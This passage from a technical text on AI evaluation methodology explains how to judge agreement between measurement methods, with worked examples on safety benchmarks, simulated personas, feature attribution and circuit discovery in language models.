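A misplaced cut-off can also reduce kappa to 0. The small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions would have a kappa of 0 with any other method, because a method that always gives the same verdict agrees with others only as often as chance predicts. Yet the scores behind its answers separated valid from invalid conclusions quite well. When verdicts come from scores, it is worth comparing the scores too.

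### Overlap between lists of components

Interpretability methods often return a list of the components that matter most for some behaviour. GPT-2 small, a widely studied language model, has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. If two methods each picked ten heads at random, each head on one list would have a 10/144 chance of being on the other, so the lists would share 10 × 10/144 ≈ 0.69 heads on average. They would share three or more only about 2% of the time, so an overlap of three looks like real agreement.

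That calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be picked. Suppose instead that both methods favour the last four layers for some reason unrelated to the behaviour, and pick at random from the 48 heads there. The expected overlap rises to 2.1, and three or more shared heads turn up about a third of the time, so an overlap of three is unremarkable.

A better baseline is the overlap between one method's list of heads for the behaviour and the other method's list for an unrelated behaviour. If the two lists share four heads when both are for name completion, and also share four when one is for name completion and the other for date comparison, the shared heads are probably ones that are active in many tasks. Agreement scores for feature attributions need the same kind of baseline.

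### Why a high correlation can hide an offset

Medicine has the same problem as AI evaluation. The University of York's *Assessing Agreement Between Methods Of Clinical Measurement* explains that doctors can rarely measure directly how much blood the heart pumps with each beat without risk to the patient, so they have to compare a new method with an established one rather than with the true value. In 1986, Bland and Altman's *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement* criticised researchers for often analysing these comparisons with correlation coefficients, which it called misleading.

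In a hypothetical example, a human rater and a judge model each estimate the percentage of a model's reports that contain a falsehood.

| Model | Human | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| D | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| E | 21 | 33 | 12 |
| F | 25 | 35 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.99, yet the judge's figure is about ten points too high for every model, or the human's is ten points too low. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so adding ten to every score from one rater doesn't change it. The gap doesn't matter for ranking the models. But if a company refuses to release any model above 20%, it would block two models using the human ratings and four using the judge's.

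Bland and Altman (1992), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describe their alternative as a method based on the mean and standard deviation of the differences. Here the mean difference is 10 points and the standard deviation is 1.4. The "limits of agreement" are 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, at 7.2 and 12.8, and about 95% of differences should fall between them if the differences are roughly normally distributed. Six models are far too few to estimate the limits precisely. A Bland-Altman plot shows each model as a point, with the average of its two scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical.

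The plot shows patterns that the summary figures don't. If the points slope upwards, the judge overestimates by more for models with more falsehoods, and subtracting ten from every score would be the wrong correction. If they fan out, the methods agree well on good models but poorly on bad ones. A single point far from the others represents a model whose transcripts somebody should read. The plot can't show which method is at fault. It also has no universal pass mark, so the user has to decide how large a difference would be tolerable, preferably before seeing the data.

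Differences only make sense when both methods use the same units, so a probe's raw score can't be subtracted from a percentage. Where the units do match, some researchers prefer a single number, Lin's concordance correlation coefficient:

ρ_c = 2 r s_x s_y / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

where r is the ordinary correlation, s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. It falls below r when the means or the spreads differ. In the example it is 0.53, with variances calculated by dividing by six.

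Another weakness of correlation is that it depends on how varied the models are. Suppose two methods each have an error variance of 10. Over a set of models whose true values have a variance of 100, they should correlate at 100/110 = 0.91. Over a set whose true values have a variance of 10, they should correlate at 10/20 = 0.50. The typical difference between the methods is the same in both sets. A researcher can therefore raise a correlation just by adding very weak models, and a high correlation over models of all sizes is weak evidence that the methods can tell this year's leading models apart.

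### The ceiling that noise puts on agreement

Two methods can measure the same thing and still correlate poorly because each of them is noisy. The attenuation formula shows how much noise lowers a correlation:

r_observed = r_stable × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Reliability is the correlation between repeated runs of one method, and r_stable is the correlation the two methods' scores would have if each were averaged over infinitely many runs. The formula holds when the two methods' noise is uncorrelated, because such noise adds to the variance of each method's scores but not to their covariance.

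If both methods have a reliability of 0.7, the square root of their product is √0.49 = 0.7. Since r_stable cannot exceed 1, we should not expect the methods to correlate above 0.7, even if they measure the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.6 is close to that ceiling, and the corrected value is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the same 0.6 would correct to only 0.63, and noise would explain little of the shortfall.

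Agreement in a sample can exceed the ceiling by luck. If it clearly does so in a large sample, the noise in the two methods probably isn't independent. Two judges scoring the same transcripts could easily share noise, since a run in which the model happened to behave badly would worsen both scores.

The corrected figure still includes the effects of recurring errors, because averaging over many runs doesn't remove them. It therefore isn't the correlation between the targets, and two methods with a shared fault could have a corrected correlation of 1 and both be wrong.

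### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's matrix puts these comparisons in one table. It requires at least two targets, each measured by at least two methods. Suppose researchers measure sycophancy and overconfidence in a group of models, once with a self-report questionnaire and once with a judge model that scores their behaviour. The correlations below are invented.

| | Questionnaire: sycophancy | Questionnaire: overconfidence | Judge: sycophancy | Judge: overconfidence |
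|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questionnaire: sycophancy** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Questionnaire: overconfidence** | 0.45 | (0.85) | | |
| **Judge: sycophancy** | **0.60** | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| **Judge: overconfidence** | 0.25 | **0.55** | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* notes that they replace the 1.0s on the diagonal of an ordinary correlation table. They should be the highest values in the table, since a method should agree with itself more than with anything else.

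The bold figures are the correlations between different methods for the same target, and researchers check them in this order:

1. **Are they clearly above zero, and large enough to matter?** At 0.60 and 0.55 they are. This is convergent validity, and many comparisons of methods stop here.

2. **Are they higher than the correlations that share neither target nor method?** Those are 0.20 and 0.25, so they are. If the questionnaire's sycophancy score had predicted the judge's overconfidence score just as well as the judge's sycophancy score, it would have had no particular connection with sycophancy.

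3. **Are they higher than the correlations between different targets measured by the same method?** Those are 0.45 for the questionnaire and 0.40 for the judge, so they are, though by less. This is the hardest comparison to pass, because a common method raises the figures that the bold ones have to beat.

4. **Do the targets relate to one another in the same way whichever method is used?** If sycophancy is closer to overconfidence than to some other trait on the questionnaire, it should be closer on the judge's scores too. With only two targets there is nothing to compare, so this check needs at least three.

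In the table, sycophancy and overconfidence correlate at 0.20 to 0.25 when measured by different methods and at 0.40 to 0.45 when measured by the same method, so the method effect is about 0.2. If the questionnaire correlation had been 0.70 instead of 0.45, with the bold correlations unchanged, a model's general way of filling in questionnaires would have influenced its scores more than the traits did.

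Unequal noise can distort these comparisons because it lowers some correlations more than others. Marsh and his co-authors extend the approach to latent correlations, which a statistical model estimates after allowing for measurement error. Such refinements don't help if the methods share a fault specific to one target. For example, if the questionnaire and the judge both scored politeness as sycophancy, the sycophancy figures would still pass all the checks.

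### How general ability makes everything correlate

More capable models tend to do better on almost everything, and this alone can make two benchmarks agree. If each benchmark correlates at 0.8 with general ability and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 among 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice tasks, over 4,395 models. Two tasks that involve recalling details from a list correlated at 0.93. Even the least related pair, a task about sport and one about working out who is lying, had a positive correlation of 0.11. A correlation of 0.64 between a new benchmark and an established one would therefore show only that they were about as related as a typical pair of benchmarks.

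Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's score from the model's parameter count and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size is an imperfect stand-in for ability, since it accounted for only 12% of the variation in scores on the lying task and 52% on the task it predicted best. Better training data also improves a model at many tasks at once, so some of the remaining correlation may still reflect general ability.

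Completely removing the effect of general ability can also be a mistake. A model needs some skill to carry out a complicated deception, so a statistical correction for ability might remove part of the target. A comparison target avoids this problem if it depends on general ability about as much as the real target does but is otherwise unrelated to the real target. Agreement on the real target then has to exceed agreement with the comparison target.

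### What 56 benchmarks measure

Desai and colleagues applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks. They sorted the 17 capability benchmarks into four concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and the 39 safety benchmarks into seven, such as refusal and bias. They tested 53 models, whose publicly known sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two benchmarks rank the models and ignore the size of the gaps between scores.

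They first excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible range of scores, so the scores barely separated the better models. The other four ranked three models in a different order from HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results, mostly because of formatting. For example, the instructions for one benchmark, bAbI, called for a one-word answer, but 52 questions required two words, such as "west north" for a route, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. The exclusions seem sensible, though three models are too few to support a ranking well, and excluding a benchmark because it disagrees with earlier results itself uses agreement as validation.

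The researchers found the weak agreement among safety benchmarks by comparing how the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models. They also analyzed answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers using either one ability score per model for both benchmarks or a separate score for each. Separate scores improved the AUC by an average of 0.012 for two benchmarks of the same capability and 0.032 for two of the same safety concept. Both improvements are small, but the larger one for safety is further evidence that safety benchmarks with the same label have less in common than capability benchmarks with the same label.

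Except for summarisation, capability concepts were hard to tell apart. Separate scores improved the AUC by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

Desai and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) as an exception because the pair gained the most from separate scores, with an improvement of 0.062. But models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, which is what a single tendency to refuse would produce. For example, a model that refused everything would get full marks for refusal and none for avoiding over-refusal. The researchers ignore the sign of a correlation when they test individual benchmarks, and by that standard a strong inverse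 relationship is evidence that the two are poorly separated.

#### Format or concept?

In the regression on scoring formats, sharing a format predicted agreement (0.526) but sharing a concept did not (−0.058). The regression covered only the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and it grouped formats into just two categories, judge-scored and everything else.

The result is weaker evidence for a method effect than it appears. All the judge-scored benchmarks in that group tested refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks were judge-scored, so the regression could hardly distinguish the effect of judge scoring from the effect of testing refusal. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also counted as sharing a format, so any general ability they had in common would have raised the coefficient for format. When the researchers divided the formats into three (multiple choice,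 free answers matched against a key, and free answers scored by a judge), format was still the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept, but both were statistically significant.

The exception among the refusal benchmarks, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, supports the idea of a method effect, because its rankings were more like those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than those of the judge-scored refusal benchmarks. But it is only one benchmark, and settling the question would mean measuring both refusal and reasoning in both multiple-choice and judge-scored formats, as the multitrait-multimethod matrix requires.

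The bias benchmarks come closer to that design because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. If they measured two distinct biases, BBQ's gender score should correlate more strongly with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's own race score. Desai and colleagues found the opposite: scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks. They point out that gender bias may not be a single thing that all the benchmarks could measure.

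#### Testing a single benchmark

Desai and colleagues test whether a benchmark has the wrong label by taking its average absolute correlation with benchmarks for another concept and subtracting its average absolute correlation with the other benchmarks for its own concept. A positive difference is evidence for the other concept. When BBQ's accuracy score is tested for measuring reasoning instead of bias, the difference is the 0.15 already mentioned. The label matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

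DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was closer to knowledge than to bias by 0.14 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24). It has models predict whether a described person earns more than $50,000 a year and penalises those whose answers differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequalities may therefore score worse, which is consistent with the benchmark's negative correlation with knowledge. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, was closer to over-refusal than to each of three capability concepts, by 0.52 to 0.62.

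The BBQ relabelling is more secure than the DecodingTrust-Fair one because its hypothesis came from other researchers' earlier work. Desai and colleagues chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair against knowledge after seeing that the two were strongly correlated in their own data, which makes a positive result more likely. Neither test controls for general ability. A benchmark that measured only general ability might also correlate more strongly with reasoning than with bias, so the BBQ result is better evidence that the score doesn't mainly measure bias than that it measures reasoning in particular. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for a dominant ability and suggest doing so in future work. Their findings did hold when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

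Their other main caveat is that a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not be correlated. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, for example, which adds together five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The signs need not correlate for the score to be useful, because it is meant to cover several things that can go wrong. If bias is similar, researchers should look for agreement on each part separately. To keep this caveat from excusing any lack of agreement, a benchmark's designers need to name the parts in advance and explain which other measures should agree with each one.

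### Simulated personas

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Campbell and Fiske's design. It had language models act as particular people and measured six personality traits in three ways. Each simulated person filled in a questionnaire, chose what to do in 30 situations where every option had a preset score, and answered 18 open questions that a judge model marked. Of the people simulated, 75 were celebrities and fictional characters from the Personality Database, a website whose users vote on personalities. The rest were two sets of 100 anonymous users whom the models knew only from chats with an AI system.

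For the well-known people, different methods for the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average. The researchers ran 360 tests, each on one trait, one pair of methods, one model and one kind of description of the person. The correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. In 79%, it was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and in 71%, it was higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. All three conditions held in 68%. For the two sets of chat users, the average correlations were 0.69 and 0.61, and 75% and 63% of tests met all three conditions.

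The failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three sets. Among the well-known people, the correlations between methods for creative imagination exceeded the same-method correlations in only 18% of tests. Its questionnaire scores still correlated at 0.67 with the choices in situations and at 0.52 with the open answers, which would have looked respectable without the other comparisons. The low pass rate may be partly because intellectual curiosity, another of the six traits, belongs to the same broad dimension of personality, so the two traits could be related in reality and not only because they were measured by the same method.

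These results are much tidier than those for the safety benchmarks, partly because one team wrote or adapted all three instruments for the same six definitions. Desai and colleagues had to group benchmarks that different people had designed with different ideas of refusal or bias. But in the study of personas, the same model also produced all three sets of answers for each simulated person, which is a source of agreement that the benchmarks lack.

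Zhang and colleagues could check this for the well-known people using the website's votes. When a model was given only a person's dialogue, its behaviour correlated with its own questionnaire answers at 0.65 to 0.78, depending on the model, but with the votes at 0.47 to 0.55. The model's style may have inflated the higher figures. The votes are also crude, covering only five broad dimensions, and noise in them would reduce the lower figures, according to the attenuation formula. The researchers say they cannot separate the two causes.

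Those correlations are calculated across the six traits of one person, so zero is the wrong baseline. If most people score as more respectful than volatile, one person's questionnaire will correlate with almost anybody's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether behaviour matched the right person's questionnaire better than it matched the other 74. The right questionnaire was the best match 15% of the time for choices in situations and 10% for open answers, compared with 1.3% by chance. So the agreement partly reflects the individual, although somebody else's questionnaire was usually a better match.

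Constant offsets were also common. For respectfulness among one set of chat users, the questionnaire and the open answers had an ordinary correlation of 0.79 but a concordance coefficient of only 0.43. The two methods ranked people similarly but disagreed about how respectful they were. That is adequate for comparing ways of describing a person to a model, which was the researchers' purpose, but not for stating how respectful a simulated person is. To reduce the influence of a shared model, the researchers suggest getting the questionnaire answers from a different model, or from the real user where possible.

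## Comparing interpretability methods with one another

The oldest comparisons between interpretability methods come from feature attribution, which tries to identify the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction. Two credible attribution methods can give different results, and studies of circuits have since found the same problem.

### Feature attribution

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought raw importance values could not be compared between methods, so they looked for disagreement in the top features, the order of the features and the signs of their contributions. One interviewee had seen one method show a bankruptcy contributing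 to a loan denial and another show it contributing to an approval.

Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these complaints. The last column of the table gives each measure's average value for two random rankings of seven features, using the top five features and signs set by coin toss.

| Measure | What it counts | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both methods list | 0.71 |
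| Sign agreement | Share listed by both with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | Share listed by both in the same position | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share listed by both with the same sign and position | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two orders | 0 |

The researchers used seven features and a top-five cutoff for COMPAS, a dataset about 4,937 criminal defendants. They observed that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were higher than the other measures on this dataset. Random rankings would produce the same pattern, so we can infer little about the methods from it.

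Comparing pairs of methods on a single measure avoids this problem. The study applied six methods to models trained on two tables of personal data, a set of news articles and a set of images. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from one pair disagreed strongly with methods from the other. On the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On the images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions, shared 95% of their top regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

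The formulas explain why the gradient methods split into two groups. Suppose a lender's model computes a score as

0.5 × (years in current job) − 3 × (missed payments)

and an applicant has spent ten years in the job and missed no payments. The gradient is the change in the score per unit of each feature, so it gives 0.5 and −3, and missed payments come top. Gradient × input multiplies these by the applicant's own values and gives 5 and 0, so the job comes top. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which changes nothing in a linear model. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance, which gives 5 and 0 again if the baseline is zero. All four methods describe this model correctly. Two of them answer what would change the score, and the other two answer what it is made of.

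Practitioners rarely resolved disagreements by asking which question they wanted answered. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method was inherently better, for instance because its paper was more recent. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The paper's headline figure is that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do. That figure comes from a question about participants' own work and is based on 12 of 14 people.

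### Should attention agree with attribution?

Attention weights set how much a language model draws on each word when it combines information from several words. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that these weights do not explain a model's predictions, because the weights ranked words differently from attribution methods. Other researchers then presented closer agreement with attribution methods as evidence that their versions of attention were more faithful. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) objected to treating such agreement as evidence of faithfulness.

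They compared attention with five attribution methods on five datasets. The classifiers were DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Their main objection is that the attribution methods failed the same test. On DistilBERT, no two methods correlated above 0.29 on any dataset, except for two pairs in which one method builds on the other. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18. If the established methods disagree with one another, it is hard to see why attention should have to agree with them.

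Neely and colleagues also argue that similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. Their example is the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", where heatmaps from six methods look alike but the average τ is 0.01. The example is weaker than it seems, because the heatmaps probably have less in common than they appear to. The sentence has 15 tokens, counting punctuation and two markers. If every method had put the same three tokens on top and ordered everything else at random, the average τ would be about 0.34 rather than 0.01.

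Their remaining objection is that there may be no single ideal ranking for the methods to find. The lender's model supports this, since it has two correct rankings.

The strongest reply comes from their own results for the BiLSTM, where the attribution methods did agree on its two sentiment datasets. LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of masking words and works in a largely different way from the others, correlated with them at 0.44 to 0.65. Attention correlated with the same five methods at only 0.11 to 0.25. The main objection therefore holds for the transformer but not for the BiLSTM setting, which is close to the one Jain and Wallace studied when the argument started.

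The reply shows that attention weights and attributions measure different things on that model, but it still doesn't establish that attention is wrong or that the attributions are right. Rank correlation can therefore be used to reject the claim that two methods measure the same quantity, but not to validate either method.

Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition, alongside other diagnostic tests. The appeal to intuition is the weakest part of the paper, because if a model judges film reviews by a stray punctuation mark, the correct explanation will look wrong to people. Even randomising the model's weights to see whether the attribution changes would be a better test.

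Later work has changed how methods are compared more than what the comparisons find. Researchers who study language models increasingly locate components instead of ranking words, and they can remove the components a method selected to see whether the behaviour survives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) credits Hanna and colleagues with arguing in 2024 that overlap alone is a poor way to compare circuits, and that researchers should also compare how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which has to be measured separately from the lists of components.

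### How the methods choose a circuit

To choose a circuit by activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that differs in the detail that determines the answer. The researcher then reruns the clean prompt once for each component, replacing that component's activation with its activation from the corrupted run. A component's effect is how much this replacement lowers the model's preference for the right answer. The circuit consists of the components with the largest effects. Testing a thousand components takes a thousand extra runs.

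Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

where the gradient is the slope of the model's score with respect to the activation. This is accurate only where the score changes roughly in a straight line. Suppose the score rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. The clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, so patching lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, and the estimated effect is therefore zero too. EAP-IG, a popular variant, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean runs. The average slope here is 1/3, and −3 × 1/3 gives the correct effect of −1. In a real network everything changes together along that path, so the answer is no longer exact. (EAP stands for edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection through which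 one component reads another's output.)

ACDC instead starts with the whole network and prunes it. It goes through the edges in turn, replacing each one's signal with the signal from the corrupted run, and removes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. Each decision therefore depends on which edges it has already removed.

Many of these methods are close relatives, which limits what their agreement can show.

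| Pair | What they share | What agreement checks |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching and EAP | The effect they estimate, the prompt pairs | The straight-line approximation |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Also most of the formula | Whether averaging the slope matters |
| EAP-IG and RelP, which replaces the gradient with another backward signal | The activation differences, the prompt pairs | The choice of backward signal |
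| ACDC and EAP-IG | Patching as the basic operation, the prompt pairs | The approximation, and the effect of removing edges in sequence |
| EAP-IG and CD-T, which tracks relevant and irrelevant parts of each activation forwards | The model and the task | More than an approximation |

If edge attribution patching (EAP) and activation patching select the same heads, EAP's approximation of activation patching worked. This agreement doesn't confirm the mechanism, because a badly chosen corrupted prompt would distort both results. Disagreement is more informative because both methods estimate the same effect, so at least one estimate is wrong. Patching the disputed components individually will show which.

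### What happened when researchers compared circuits

The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the drink. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to test six algorithms in their own software library, CircuitKIT. They counted how many of each algorithm's top 15 components were among the 15 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. They also measured how much of the behaviour each circuit recovered, first with the rest of the network patched from the corrupted run and then with it set to zero.

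| Algorithm | Recovery, rest patched | Recovery, rest set to zero | Known heads in top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP (another gradient variant) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit (learns which components to mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

The three gradient methods agree well with the known heads, but this counts as roughly one piece of evidence. They use nearly the same formula, and the earlier researchers had also found the heads by patching and ablating components.

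CD-T appears to be an exception because its circuit recovers the behaviour but contains none of the known heads. This lack of overlap is almost no evidence about whether CD-T can find the right heads, because it mostly selected MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. All twelve of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks were among its fifteen choices, so at most three choices could have matched the known heads. Three heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would miss all fifteen known ones about 72% of the time. The test also used only one random seed and compared each algorithm with the known heads, not with the other algorithms.

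Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, compared two algorithms directly. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its 1,000 examples. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no components in common.

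EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. This result fails the hardest of Campbell and Fiske's checks, because the choice of method affected the list more than the choice of task did.

Part of the reason is that EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks, which made up over 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. Li and Subramani also tested the effect of removing each circuit from the model. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, compared with 5.4 points for RelP. Most of the parts that matter in the EAP-IG circuits matter to every task.

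With single MLP neurons as the unit, the two methods overlapped even less, at 0.16. This may still be better evidence of convergence than the overlap of 0.23, because circuits for different tasks now shared almost no neurons, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Removing a task's own neurons also did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. However, few neurons recurred across examples, and a task's circuit typically contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in any one example.

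The studies even disagree about which algorithm works. In the test by Seth and colleagues, EAP-IG recovered everything and ACDC recovered very little. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the reverse on another task in four larger models, where ACDC circuits answered 88% to 96% of questions correctly and EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges answered 2% to 15%. Each comparison's setup favoured the algorithm that did better. Seth and colleagues limited circuits to a fixed number of whole components, and they acknowledge that ACDC's list of edges does not convert well to that format. Bayat Makou and colleagues set the circuit size from ACDC's output, and EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so it can keep edges that don't connect to one another.

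Whether a test keeps whole components or only selected edges can by itself make a large difference to the result. Keeping a component with all its outgoing edges also keeps many edges the algorithm didn't select. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a core set of edges this way, its accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected edges. A fair comparison of two algorithms would test both at the same level, either components or edges, and over a range of sizes.

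### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each supply the name that completes a sentence, and either is enough. Patching only one changes nothing because the other still works, so activation patching misses both. ACDC removes whichever head it visits first and then has to keep the other. Two runs that visit the heads in different orders will return {A} and {B}, which have a Jaccard index of 0 even though both circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

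*Non-identifiability* means that the evidence fits more than one answer and that collecting more evidence of the same kind doesn't help choose between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of some small networks trained on logical functions. Méloux and colleagues found several error-free circuits for a network and several interpretations of each circuit, and the number of explanations grew rapidly with network size.

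*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same thing in real language models. In its copying task, a model sees a string of unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the word that followed them the first time. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three fresh samples of each. They used ACDC to extract a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

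Circuits from different samples of the same frequency band differed nearly as much as circuits from different bands, so the differences between bands don't show that the model handles rare words by a separate mechanism. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions did practically as well as the complete circuits.

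A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow either of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. Their procedure detected the difference. Still, some results suggest that the circuits for rarer and more common words are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words scored 92% on the more common ones, but circuits from the more common words scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which is plausible. A second task did not show the same pattern.

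The study also compares ACDC with EAP-IG. Setting that comparison beside ACDC's agreement with itself changes how it looks.

| Pythia model | Jaccard index, ACDC with ACDC | Jaccard index, ACDC with EAP-IG | Accuracy, ACDC circuit | Accuracy, EAP-IG circuit of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
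| 1B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

In every model, the overlap between the two methods is 71% to 76% of the overlap between repeated ACDC runs. The low overlap of 0.28 in the largest model is therefore mostly due to ACDC's lists varying between runs on that model, and that figure alone overstates the conflict between the methods.

The accuracy columns show that EAP-IG circuits of the size that gave the overlap of 0.28 barely work, so that overlap is not a case of two faithful circuits with different components. The evidence for non-identifiability comes from repeated runs of ACDC, whose circuits do work. A researcher who cites non-identifiability to defend two conflicting circuits has to show first that each one reproduces the behaviour, by a stated definition of faithfulness.

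### The level at which methods should agree

ACDC and EAP-IG selected different edges but led to the same answer to the study's question. Bayat Makou and colleagues enlarged the EAP-IG circuits until the circuits recovered at least half of the model's accuracy. Even then, circuits from one frequency band had an advantage of less than five percentage points on that band. So whether the methods agreed depends on whether one compares components, function or the predicted effects of interventions.

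Two methods have to identify the same components if someone plans to act on them. An engineer who wants to delete a behaviour by editing three attention heads needs to know that these are the right three, and that other behaviours don't depend on them. If a second, equally faithful circuit uses different heads, the behaviour may remain after the edit.

Two circuits agree on *function* when they give the same outputs. This is a fairly weak requirement, because the algorithms choose circuits to reproduce the model's outputs, and circuits that each match the model will match each other. The comparison becomes informative on inputs unlike those used to find the circuits, or on individual mistakes. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. Unrelated mistakes would produce similar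 figures: two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples by chance, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The circuits succeed about equally often, but these figures give little sign that they fail on the same examples.

The *predicted effect of an intervention* is the best level for a claim about mechanism. In the example of heads A and B, someone who takes {A} to be the mechanism should predict that removing A from the full model stops the behaviour. It doesn't, because B takes over, and the prediction for {B} fails in the same way. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but neither correctly describes how the model produces it. The correct account, "A or B", predicts that removing both heads stops the behaviour and removing either one alone does not. Researchers can test that prediction without already knowing the mechanism, much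 as replacing Texas with California tested the explanation of the answer "Austin".

Real circuits are less extreme than this. Removing a complete ACDC circuit from the Pythia models reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero in all 75 cases, which would not happen if the models had an entirely separate alternative. More likely, there is a core that every run needs, plus edges that can substitute for one another. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that most runs select. This is sensible, though it would discard both A and B if each appeared in half the runs.

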